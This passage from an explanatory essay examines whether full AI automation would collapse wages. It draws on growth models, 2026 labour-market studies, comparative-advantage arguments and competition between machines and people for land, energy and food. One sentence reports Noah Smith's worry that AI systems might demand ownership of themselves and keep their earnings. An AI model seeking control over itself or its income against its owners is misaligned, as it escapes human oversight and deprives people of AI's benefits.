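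Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation because only a small share of output currently pays for natural resources. This share corresponds to the land exponent in the Cobb-Douglas formula. But he limits the claim to economies not too different from today's. An economy with a thousand times as many workers would be very different. Barnett and Trammell can therefore agree on the mathematics. Trammell's approximation fits the early years of full automation better, while Barnett's main argument is about what happens once land and energy become scarce.

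Wages could also collapse without a shortage of land, a case Trammell treats separately. Suppose an economy makes the same goods in factories that run themselves and in workshops where people use tools. Investors put money wherever it earns more, so a tool in a workshop must earn as much as a machine in a factory. When the factories improve, investors move capital out of the workshops until the few remaining tools are used heavily enough to match the factories' return.

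The effect can be large. If a third of the workshops' income goes to the owners of tools and the rest to workers, a hundredfold improvement in the factories leaves the workers with a thousandth of the tools they had and cuts their wage to a tenth. Technology that made the workers ten times as productive would restore the old wage. Whether wages fall in this case depends on how quickly technology that helps workers improves compared with technology that works without them.

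### The race between automation and capital

Most of the models so far start from full automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path towards it. The paper divides all human work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to perform them. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. As computing improves, machines can take over increasingly complex tasks.

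At first, automation raises wages because machines do the easy tasks cheaply, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But workers who lose their tasks to machines compete for the ones that are left, and this competition eventually outweighs the gain. Past a certain point, so few human tasks remain that some people must do work machines can also do, and everyone's wage drops to what a unit of capital earns.

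The more capital an economy has, the later this point comes. If capital and labour are equal, as the model measures them, it comes when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, it comes when machines can do ten elevenths of tasks, or 91 per cent. In one example of the second kind, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon drop by about 85 per cent.

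Wages therefore depend on a race between automation, which reduces the number of human tasks, and saving, which builds up capital and keeps labour scarce. If some tasks always remain for humans, the paper's formulas and parameter values imply that long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18 per cent a year wages collapse. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

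| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise for ever |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

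In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year even though wages stagnate. The paper's starting values imply that the wage settles at about 36 per cent of its initial level. That would be a terrible pay cut for most workers in rich countries, but it would not bring them close to starvation.

Trammell objects to how Korinek and Suh argue that wages would settle at a low level. He says they take a formula that roughly fits today's economy and make machines increasingly good substitutes for workers while holding the formula's share parameter fixed. Nothing in economics requires that parameter to stay fixed. Once substitution is perfect, a formula of this kind reduces to Y = sK + (1 − s)L, where s is the share parameter, so the wage is 1 − s. If s stays at 0.35, the wage is 0.65, but if s rises to 0.9 as substitution improves, the wage is 0.1. One can get almost any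 final wage by choosing how s changes. The 36 per cent figure also calls for caution, because it depends on the assumption that a unit of capital and a unit of labour are equally good at every automated task.

Korinek and Suh also add a fixed factor, such as minerals, to the model, with an exponent of 0.10. Even under business as usual, wages then peak after about 10 years, and after about 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. The shortage of minerals reduces the return on further investment, so automation outpaces capital accumulation even though some tasks always remain for humans. In other extensions, automated research raises wages along with other incomes, and wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

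### What labour-market data show so far

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the American payroll company ADP. They study 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, at firms they can follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compare employment in the more and less exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

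The study finds no widespread job losses. Employment in its sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

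Firms have mostly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed more of them. Employment has declined mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. It is flat or rising in those where people mainly use AI to assist their work.

The study does not establish that AI caused the gap. Among firms the researchers could follow from 2018, young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation cuts this difference to about 9 points, and among firms followed from 2021, the adjusted difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Education could explain the gap, or AI could be replacing knowledge that people learn at college. Some differences between the two groups of occupations also predate ChatGPT. The researchers add in a summary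 of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

Government records partly support the payroll findings. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau paper, links greater exposure to AI with fewer early-career hires in most sectors, starting right after ChatGPT's release. It also reports signs that some of these trends shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

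Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment using June to August 2026 data from the Current Population Survey, the American government's monthly household survey. According to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), 7.3 per cent of graduates aged 22 to 25 who had not gone on to further study were unemployed, within the range of 6.3 to 7.8 per cent for summers since 2022. Their unemployment did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

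Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a warehouse job lowers employment in an exposed occupation but doesn't add to unemployment. In the payroll sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. The graduate may still earn less than they hoped, which the unemployment rate does not measure.

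Young graduates have a harder time than most workers. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) puts unemployment in June at 5.7 per cent for recent graduates aged 22 to 27, against 4.1 per cent for all workers. Some economists blame remote work, because firms may be reluctant to train beginners who work from home. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that a New York Fed analysis reached this conclusion, and quotes the economist David Deming, who says junior hiring began to drop about six months before ChatGPT's release. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between unemployment and remote work, but in the payroll data, allowing for remote work reduces the gap only from about 18 points to 15.

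Other evidence suggests that AI is at most part of the explanation. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen for young workers without degrees, who are much less likely to have AI-exposed jobs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment. But it also cites a study of an online labour platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent.

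It is hard to blame AI for the earliest part of the decline, because few firms were using it then. Employ America, a research group, notes that only 3.7 per cent of American firms reported using AI in the first round of a Census Bureau survey in September 2023, and that graduates' advantage in the job market had been shrinking since the 2010s. Use has since grown quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers say they use AI, and TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports that the median firm's monthly AI spending per employee has doubled since the end of 2025. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which AI is used enough at work to detect an effect on graduates, and that later classes could fare worse.

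Models of full automation can't be tested yet, because current AI systems do only some of the work that people do. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise before they collapse, so steady employment and pay in 2026 would be consistent with both that scenario and business as usual.

The studies also measure something different from what the models predict. Most of them compare exposed workers with less exposed ones, so if AI lowered everyone's pay by 20 per cent, the comparison would show no change. The models usually assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one, whereas the payroll data show firms hiring fewer young people and leaving base pay largely unchanged. To see whether Barnett's long run was approaching, economists would have to watch the share of income that goes to the owners of land and other natural resources. That share is small today, and for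 his argument to hold, scarcity of such resources would have to limit what each worker can produce much more than it does now.

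## Whether comparative advantage would keep humans employed

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith borrows a textbook story about a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. He hires the secretary anyway, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend making deals, which earns far more. Smith thinks many humans could keep well-paid jobs for the same reason, even if AI became better than people at everything.

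In Smith's argument, computing power takes the place of the venture capitalist's time. Its supply is limited at any moment, so its owners will put it to the most valuable uses and leave other work to people. In his example, a given amount of computing power could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it for an appointment means giving up $2,000 of engineering work, so the human sees the patient.

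### A chip and a courier

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than another producer would. The invented figures below compare a human with a chip that can either draw up designs or steer a delivery robot.

| | Designs in an hour | Deliveries in an hour | Designs given up for each delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Human | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

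The chip is faster at both jobs, but it could produce two designs in the time it takes to make one delivery. The human could produce only a fifth of a design in the time they need for a delivery, so the human has the comparative advantage in deliveries. If a firm with one chip needs five deliveries, the chip can make them in half an hour and spend the next half hour producing 10 designs. If the firm hires the human as a courier, it gets the five deliveries and 20 designs.

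An hour of the courier's work saves the firm half a chip-hour, so the firm will pay at most what half a chip-hour costs. If the price of a chip-hour falls from $4 to 40 cents, the most the firm will pay the courier falls from $2 an hour to 20 cents. The figures in the table don't change, so the courier keeps the comparative advantage and the job, but earns a tenth as much. If a day's food and shelter cost $8, the courier would have to work 40 hours to pay for them instead of four.

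This calculation holds the price of food and shelter constant. If cheap computing made both ten times cheaper too, 20 cents would buy as much as $2 did before. Workers' purchasing power therefore depends on whether the price of computing falls faster than the price of what people need.

The courier could also lose the job if the work requires another scarce resource. Suppose deliveries need a van that costs $1 an hour to rent, and chip-hours cost 40 cents. The chip makes five deliveries in half an hour, for 20 cents of computing and 50 cents of van time. The courier takes a full hour, so the van alone costs $1, and the firm would lose money by using the courier instead of the chip, even if the courier worked for nothing. According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, his argument relies on simplifying assumptions that break down when conditions differ too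 much from the original ones. This example violates the assumption that workers use up only their own time.

### Whether computing would stay expensive

Readers told Smith that he had underestimated how cheap computing would get. He replied that no amount of computing would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that more AI makes society richer, which increases demand for what AI produces and so raises the value of AI's best uses. Smith imagines an economy that produces $10 million per person each year, in which people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

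Higher demand keeps a price up only if supply can't catch up. If a chip-hour sells for $4 and costs 40 cents to provide, investors will build chips until the price falls to about 40 cents, just as they would keep copying Hanson's emulated engineers. A rich patient who could afford $2,000 for a human doctor has little reason to pay it if a machine gives equally good treatment for $20, unless the patient wants a human. The venture capitalist's secretary is safer because the venture capitalist can't be copied to do the typing.

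Smith expects the supply of computing to lag because chip factories are hard to build. He cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. At that rate, the cost would have risen about a hundredfold between 1980 and 2007. But *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites figures showing that the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold over the same period. Expensive factories have not so far kept computing scarce, and machines that could do all human work could also build factories.

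Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025) cites historical evidence. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities, transport and communications have exposed the average worker to tens or hundreds of millions of new competitors, many of them more able, yet the incomes of less skilled workers rose. Tabarrok's explanation is that highly skilled people can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, so they leave the assembly line to others.

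A month later, in *What about the horses*, he conceded that comparative advantage was not the main reason wages rose. They rose mostly because technology and investment grew faster than the workforce. The history still shows that people can prosper alongside more able competitors, but nobody could copy those competitors the way they can copy software.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, derives a general version of the limit on the courier's pay. He assumes that some finite amount of computing can do any kind of work, including physical work through machines, and that computing power is limited at any time but grows without bound. He also assumes that markets are competitive, returns to scale are constant, and computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. His chapter is a preliminary draft and may not have gone through formal review.

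Under these assumptions, the wage of someone who does work that machines also do converges to:

wage = A × CEU

A is the extra output from one more unit of computing. CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the amount of computing needed to replace the person in the task of theirs that takes the most computing. For the courier, CEU is half a chip-hour and A is the price of a chip-hour.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, is essential for growth, while the economy can keep growing without any increase in supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. Machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, even where humans have a comparative advantage. The amount of work humans can do is fixed, so an essential task that only they performed would eventually hold back everything else. Some supplementary work may remain exclusively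 human, but only if it pays less than automating it would cost.

Labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then provide less than one part in 10^26 of all computing, and nearly all income would go to the computers' owners.

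A tiny share of income need not mean a low wage. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI by imagining that some workers move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they could produce more there than they add to the economy outside it, the move would increase total output. A competitive economy would already have captured any such gain, so workers outside the zone must, on average, earn at least the old wage.

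This offers limited reassurance to people worried about their pay in 2026, because the old wage in the proof is what people would earn in an economy with no computing. Wages could drop far from today's level without falling below that baseline. The proof also covers only the sum of all wages, so some workers could lose heavily. For example, if software progress sets the pace of automation, pay for a skill drops suddenly when machines master its last remaining task.

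The zone would also have to bid against the AGI economy for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if such resources limit output, although he thinks AGI would help expand their supply. He adds that the total income from wages and land would still rise. But a farmer who rents a field could face both a lower wage and a higher rent, without the land income that might compensate an owner.

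In Restrepo's model, adding chips doesn't keep pushing wages down. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, the value of a unit of computing settles at a constant amount of goods, and wages settle with it. The courier's pay, measured in food, would keep falling only if food depended on something that doesn't grow along with computing. Barnett's forecast of wages below subsistence needed the same condition.

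### Smith's exception for energy

Smith makes an exception to his own argument. Comparative advantage protects people when AI is limited by a shortage of something they don't need, such as chips. It does not protect them when energy is the limit, because people need energy too, and AI's owners could bid its price so high that people could not afford fuel or even food.

Smith suggests that governments limit the resources AI may use or tax its owners. When he republished the essay in 2026, he described it as a case for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that humans need. He does not endorse the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders advocates. He thinks most governments would act before people starved, and that they might not need to act at all, because chips could remain scarce for other reasons.

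A limit on data centres keeps chip-hours expensive, which supports the courier's wage and leaves energy for other uses. But it would also reduce what AI could produce, and if only one country imposed it, the data centres might be built elsewhere. A tax does not change the wage, but it gives people money to bid for food and leaves AI's owners with less.

### What happened to working horses

Horses are the usual counterexample, because machines put almost all of them out of work. According to *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026), the number of horses in the United States grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, while railways spread across the country. Tractors and motor vehicles then replaced them, and by 1960 only about 3 million farm horses and mules remained.

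*Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that in 1950 the horse population was 70 per cent below its peak, and in 1960 it was 85 per cent below. If the peak was about 27 million, there were some 8 million horses in 1950, so Bostrom's figure of 2 million by the early 1950s looks too low. The sources may count different animals, as some include mules or cover only farms, but they show that the decline took a few decades.

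Tabarrok's explanation in *What about the horses* is that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses. If an engine is 100 times as good as a horse at both ploughing and hauling, there is no gain from dividing the work between them. AI systems, by contrast, are much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others. The chip in the example designs 20 times as fast as the human but delivers only twice as fast.

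This probably overstates how alike horses and engines were. Unlike a tractor, a horse can find its own way home, recover from minor injuries and reproduce. Horses must therefore have kept a comparative advantage in something, but engines still replaced them.

Smith's explanation holds even if engines were imperfect substitutes for horses. Horses needed stables on expensive city land, and people had to spend time looking after them. Once motor vehicles arrived, both the land and the time earned more in other uses. Cheaper feed did not help, because feed was not the main cost. Like the courier with the van, horses did work that was worth less than the other things it used up.

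Humans differ from horses in several ways, not all of which protect jobs. The most relevant is that humans can learn to use new machines. A farmer could learn to drive a tractor and still earn a living as food became cheaper, but a horse could not. Retraining is slow, though. Smith worries that AI might take over medicine for ten years and then be moved to uses that had become more valuable, leaving medicine to people again after medical schools had declined.

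When AI makes something cheaper, people can spend what they save on other things, such as a restaurant meal or a new roof, which creates work for others. Albrecht finds that workers receive 67 per cent of the value added in the industries that buy the most software, compared with 55 per cent in those that buy the least. This is encouraging evidence about software that people operate, but much weaker evidence about systems that could replace the operators too.

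Property and votes also set humans apart from horses, but they protect people's incomes more than their jobs.

### Work for which buyers want a human

Some jobs might survive because customers want a person to do them. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, which includes teachers, nurses, therapists and guides. One of his examples is Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and began adding baristas again.

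Imas expects the sector to grow as AI makes people richer. He cites research that attributes more than three quarters of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and then services to rising incomes, and less than a quarter to changes in prices. If people mainly want different things as they get richer, they may not spend the money that AI saves them on more AI products.

Imas also has experimental evidence. In one study with Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, would not be allowed to buy it. In another, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints, and being one of a kind added 44 per cent to the value of human-made prints but only 21 per cent to that of AI-made ones. Imas concludes that people feel AI-made work could always be reproduced. But the experiment is about owning something that others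 can't have, and few patients choose a nurse for that reason.

Even a mild taste for human services could matter a great deal in theory. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell describes a person's satisfaction with the formula:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In a simple model, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services up to 1. The more machine-made goods people have, the less they value another one. If everyone has the same budget and the quantity of human services stays at 1, human services receive 9 per cent of spending when the quantity of machine-made goods is 1, 52 per cent when it is 5, and 99 per cent when it is 10.

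Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero. Other things will also stay scarce, such as natural beaches, and people may never tire of some things that machines can provide, such as extra years of life. Human services also take up customers' time. People who spend an evening at a concert with human musicians give up machine-made entertainment that might be far better, and once it is good enough, they would turn down even a free concert ticket.

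Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and wages in the sector less than 0.6 per cent, according to Forethought. The relational sector would be much larger if it included health care, which Albrecht puts at 18 per cent of GDP. But people go to a doctor mainly to get well. Restrepo doubts that parents would refuse a sick child a better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch.

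Albrecht calculates what share of income labour might still receive if AI took over 85 per cent of the economy. If at least 30 per cent of the spending on the remaining 15 per cent paid for human work, labour would receive at least 4.5 per cent of all income. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but the 15 and 30 per cent figures are both guesses. If the remaining part of the economy made up only 2 per cent of spending, the bound would fall to 0.6 per cent.

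Tabarrok puts labour's share of income at 50 to 60 per cent over the past two centuries. If it fell from 55 per cent to 4.5 per cent, the economy would have to grow about twelvefold to keep total wages the same. This would take about 26 years at 10 per cent a year, the lower of two growth rates that Smith imagines. Wages could also be very unequal, with a few famous performers earning most of the total.

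All of this demand depends on human buyers having money to spend. If AI systems kept their earnings and spent them on chips and electricity, that spending would not create jobs for baristas. Smith's argument assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, and one of his worries is that AI might one day successfully demand ownership of itself.

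## How machines could raise the price of energy, land and food

Machines could make food more expensive because computers and farms need some of the same resources. Solar panels can take up land that could grow crops. Power stations burn natural gas, which factories also use to make nitrogen fertiliser. Many data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are cooled by evaporating water that farmers may want for irrigation. Noah Smith argued that people would keep well-paid jobs, but he made an exception for this kind of competition over resources.

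Higher energy costs reach farmers quickly. According to Farm Policy News' *Farmer Sentiment Improves in March Despite Iran War Cost Increases* (2026), the Iran war raised American farmers' fuel and fertiliser costs, and 46 per cent of the 400 farmers surveyed in March named high input costs as their biggest concern. If AI companies bid up the price of natural gas, farmers would also pay more for fertiliser.

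### Food for horses

In 1821, the economist David Ricardo described a similar conflict in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his main work. According to the *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, the chapter reversed the view he had given Parliament in 1819, that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour.

In a chapter of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* that is mostly about machines replacing workers, Ricardo imagines a farmer who employs 100 men and finds that the food for 50 of them could feed horses instead and bring in a larger harvest. Replacing the men with horses benefits the farmer but harms the men, unless the farm's income grows enough for the farmer to employ both.

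Suppose each man eats one ration of grain a year, and 100 men produce 120 rations. The farmer keeps 20. With 50 men and horses that eat 50 rations, the farm produces 125, so the farmer keeps 25. The harvest has grown, yet the food that goes to workers has halved. The farmer's five extra rations could feed at most five of the 50 men who lost their places. (These figures are invented and leave out the cost of buying the horses.)

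In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Nassau Senior, another English economist, accepted this case but said it applied only to horses and working cattle, which he called "animated machines". That was reasonable when other machines ran on coal, wind or falling water. Today cars burn ethanol made from maize, and computers can run on electricity from solar panels in a former maize field. Machines can therefore reduce the supply of food even when they don't run on crops, by using land that could grow them.

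Ricardo did not want governments to discourage machinery. He expected inventions to arrive gradually and the savings they produced to create new demand for workers. He also thought that a country that rejected machines would drive its capital abroad, and that this capital would then employ nobody at home. Capital invested at home would have to employ some people, he argued, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". That last argument would not hold under full automation, because machines would no longer need workers.

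### A hectare of maize and a hectare of panels

American maize farmers harvested a record 186.5 bushels per acre in 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Crop Production 2025 Summary* (2026). At 25.4 kilograms per bushel, that is 11.7 tonnes per hectare. Maize contains 363 kilocalories per 100 grams, according to De Vries, Ferwerda and Flach, so a hectare yields about 42.5 million kilocalories, or 49 megawatt-hours (MWh) of food energy. A person who needs 2,500 kilocalories a day needs about 1.06 MWh a year, so the hectare could feed 47 people if they ate all of it.

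*Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (Bolinger and Bolinger, 2022) outlined 736 American solar plants on satellite images and compared their areas with their output. The median plant with panels that follow the sun produced 970 MWh per hectare a year, and the median plant with fixed panels produced 1,100 MWh. These figures are benchmarks for 2019 and count only the area of the panels and nearby equipment. At one Nevada plant, the panels cover 69 per cent of the leased site. At that ratio, counting the whole site would reduce 970 MWh per hectare to about 670.

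| One hectare for one year | Maize | Solar panels that follow the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 49 MWh of food | 970 MWh of electricity |
| What it could support | 47 people | 914 machines that each use as much energy as a person |
| Sales | About $1,890 | About $58,200 |
| Rent to the landowner | About $670 | About $2,500 to $4,900 |

Maize sales in the table use USDA's season-average price of $4.10 a bushel, as reported by the radio station 740 The Fan, and electricity sales use an assumed price of $60 per MWh. The farm rent is the 2026 average for Iowa cropland, $270 an acre, from an annual survey that Johanns describes for Iowa State University. The solar rent comes from an Illinois survey reported in AgriNews' *Farm managers surveyed on renewable energy agreements* (2026). In that survey, 62.5 per cent of respondents reported offers of $1,000 to $1,999 an acre and the rest reported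 higher offers. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 16 people, so they are a rough guide.

The panels collect about 20 times as much energy as the maize, even though the maize figure is a record. An AI system that used as much energy as a human body would therefore need only about a twentieth of the land. Matthew Barnett argues in his essay for Epoch AI that it might also get more done with that energy, because it would not get tired or lose concentration.

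### Why panels have not replaced crops

A landowner can earn roughly four to seven times as much from solar panels as from a tenant who grows maize. Yet solar farms cover only about 1 million of America's almost 880 million acres of farmland, and about half of that million is cropland, according to Farm Policy News.

Solar developers can afford to outbid farmers for the fields they want, because land costs much less than the panels. At an assumed cost of $1 per watt, enough panels for a hectare cost about $590,000. Even top-quality Indiana farmland costs only about $37,000 a hectare, according to Purdue University's *Purdue Farmland Values and Cash Rent Survey Results* (2026). But developers want few fields, because the equipment is expensive and each plant needs a grid connection and a buyer for its electricity. All the panels in a region also produce most around midday, so each new plant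 lowers the price that the others receive at that time.

AI systems' demand for electricity could raise food prices sharply if developers ran out of places other than farmland to build solar panels. Electricity from the panels costs about $52 per MWh before rent and running costs if their owner needs a return of 7 per cent a year over 25 years. At a price of $60 per MWh, the developer has about $3,000 an acre left each year for rent, running costs and profit, which is consistent with rents in Illinois. At $90 per MWh, nearly $15,000 an acre would be left each year.

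A farmer who had to match a rent of $15,000 would need to sell maize for about $83 a bushel, some 20 times the present price. The price of a day's supply for one person would rise from 11 cents to $2.24, before transport and milling. People in rich countries could pay this, but hundreds of millions of others could not. In this calculation, a 50 per cent rise in the price of electricity leads to a twentyfold rise in the price of maize because the solar plant sells so much energy from each acre.

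But electricity could not stay at $90 while developers could cover a desert with solar panels and sell the output for less. The Sahara covers about 9.2 million square kilometres and, at 970 MWh per hectare, could supply nearly 30 times the roughly 31 billion MWh of electricity that the world generated in 2024. Farmland would become that expensive only if deserts and other sites were full, or if power lines, politics or slow construction kept developers from using them.

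Present demand is far below that level. The International Energy Agency estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030. Solar panels could generate the 2024 amount on about 1.1 million acres, an area equal to 0.12 per cent of American farmland, and the 2030 amount on an area equal to 0.27 per cent.

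Data centres would have to use about 83 times as much electricity as they did in 2024 before the solar panels needed to power them filled a tenth of American farmland. Reaching that level would take about 32 years at the growth rate the agency projects, or between six and seven years if machine demand doubled every year. Fully automated factories that built more factories might allow demand to double every year, so the small share of land that machines use today is a poor guide to how long it would stay small.

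### Hunger when food is available

In *Ingredients of Famine Analysis*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) argues that famines often occur without any significant fall in the food supply per head. Sen used the term entitlement for the food a person can obtain through legal means, such as wages, property, trade or state support.

A labourer who earns $100 a month spends $40 of it on 20 kilograms of rice at $2 a kilogram. If other buyers push the price to $6, the same rice costs $120. The labourer then goes hungry even if the shops are full, and so does anyone else on a similar income that has not risen with the price.

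Sen's best-known example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. He argued that wartime spending had raised incomes in Calcutta and pushed up the price of rice, while the wages of rural labourers lagged behind. Critics reply that the shortage of rice was worse than he thought, and that relief based on his analysis might bring in too little food. Both explanations can apply at once, because a modest shortage raises prices and the poorest people then bear most of the shortage.

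The world currently grows far more than people eat. Project Drawdown's *Only half of calories produced on croplands are available for human consumption* reports on a study of the 50 leading crops in 2020, which found that half of their calories were available as human food, nearly 40 per cent went to livestock feed and nearly 5 per cent went to biofuels. In India 84 per cent of calories fed people, compared with about 23 per cent in the United States. Project Drawdown's *We could feed 14.5 billion with today's cropland* adds that only 5 per cent of all crop calories return to people as meat, dairy and eggs.

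If machines took a quarter of the world's cropland, people could still have enough to eat by raising fewer cattle. But a market would not necessarily take the land from cattle first. As prices rose, some people would give up beef, others could still afford it, and some of the poorest would have to eat less grain.

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), the ecologist Salvador Pueyo uses this mechanism to dispute Nick Bostrom's argument that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would make people rich. Pueyo replies that if the growth happened mostly in computing while food stayed scarce, a tiny share might buy very little food.

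Suppose people earn all income today and spend 5 per cent of it on the use of cropland. Total income then grows a thousandfold but human income only tenfold, and the rest goes to machines that also spend 5 per cent on cropland. People now account for 1 per cent of spending on cropland, so they get the use of 1 per cent of the land. If they spend half their income on cropland instead, they get about 9 per cent. That would feed about 1.3 billion people at best, if all cropland could feed 14.5 billion.

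People in this example are ten times richer by the usual measure, but most of them would still starve. The example assumes that they own no land, since landowners would share in the higher rents. It also assumes that machines spend 5 per cent of their income on farmland, which they would do only if it gave them something they could not get more cheaply elsewhere.

Pueyo also explains why machine-run firms might keep buying resources even with few human customers left. A firm's retained earnings are what it has left after paying wages, investors and taxes and replacing worn-out equipment. Firms that retain more can grow faster, so competition tends to reduce every payment to people. Firms would then sell mostly to other expanding firms. Pueyo's thought experiment describes an extreme case, because it assumes that technology is close to its limits and that there is almost no political interference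 with markets.

### What biofuels did to food prices

Pueyo compares this danger with the role of biofuels in recent famines. The comparison is apt because an engine that burns maize ethanol, like Ricardo's horses, uses crops that could feed people. Between 2000 and 2010, the share of the world's edible crop calories used for biofuels rose from about 1 per cent to 4 per cent, partly because the United States and the European Union promoted or required their use. World food prices rose steeply in 2007 and the first half of 2008, and there were riots in several poor countries.

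Estimates of how much of the rise was due to biofuels differ enormously:

| Source | Share attributed to biofuels | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Mitchell, World Bank (2008) | 70 to 75 per cent | Rise in traded food prices from 2002 to mid-2008, including knock-on effects |
| International Food Policy Research Institute (2008) | 30 per cent | Rise in average grain prices from 2000 to 2007 |
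| Ed Schafer, US agriculture secretary (2008) | 2 to 3 per cent | Rise in food prices overall |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Mitchell estimated how much energy costs and the weak dollar had contributed, then attributed the rest to biofuels and their consequences, in which he included low grain stocks, speculation and export bans by frightened governments. The institute used a model to compare prices under the actual growth in biofuels with prices under slower growth. Schafer's figure covers many foods whose prices depend little on grain. A later World Bank paper by John Baffes and Tassos Haniotis (2010) concluded that biofuels had a smaller effect than people first thought.

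Diverting a few per cent of crops to other uses can still raise food prices sharply for a while. If a 10 per cent rise in price makes people eat only 1 per cent less grain, taking away 3 per cent of the supply raises the price by about 30 per cent. Farmers respond by planting more, but only from the next season. Over the decade from 2010 to 2020, Project Drawdown reports, total calorie production grew by roughly 24 per cent, and the calories available to people grew by 17 per cent even though biofuels and livestock took a larger share.

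Biofuels are good evidence that demand from machines can make food less affordable, but weaker evidence that the effect would be permanent. The number of cars limited demand for ethanol, and governments could reduce that demand because they had created much of it. Demand from AI systems that reinvested their earnings might have no similar limit.

### What data centres have done so far

Data centres have affected prices most clearly in local electricity markets. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and in Washington, D.C., holds auctions to make sure enough power stations are available. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the later auction's cost, or 63 per cent, to existing and expected data centres. Electricity companies pass such costs on to households,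 and PJM expected the next auction, in which the price rose again, to add 1 to 5 per cent to some customers' bills.

Other causes contributed. Old power stations were closing, new ones were waiting years for a grid connection, and PJM had changed how it rates the reliability of gas plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that American states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. They pointed to the grid's fixed costs, which are lower per customer when more electricity flows through it.

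These findings are compatible. A new data centre can lower bills where the grid has spare capacity, because it helps pay for existing power lines. It raises bills where the region must quickly build new lines and power stations. Bills also depend on how regulators divide the cost between data centres and households.

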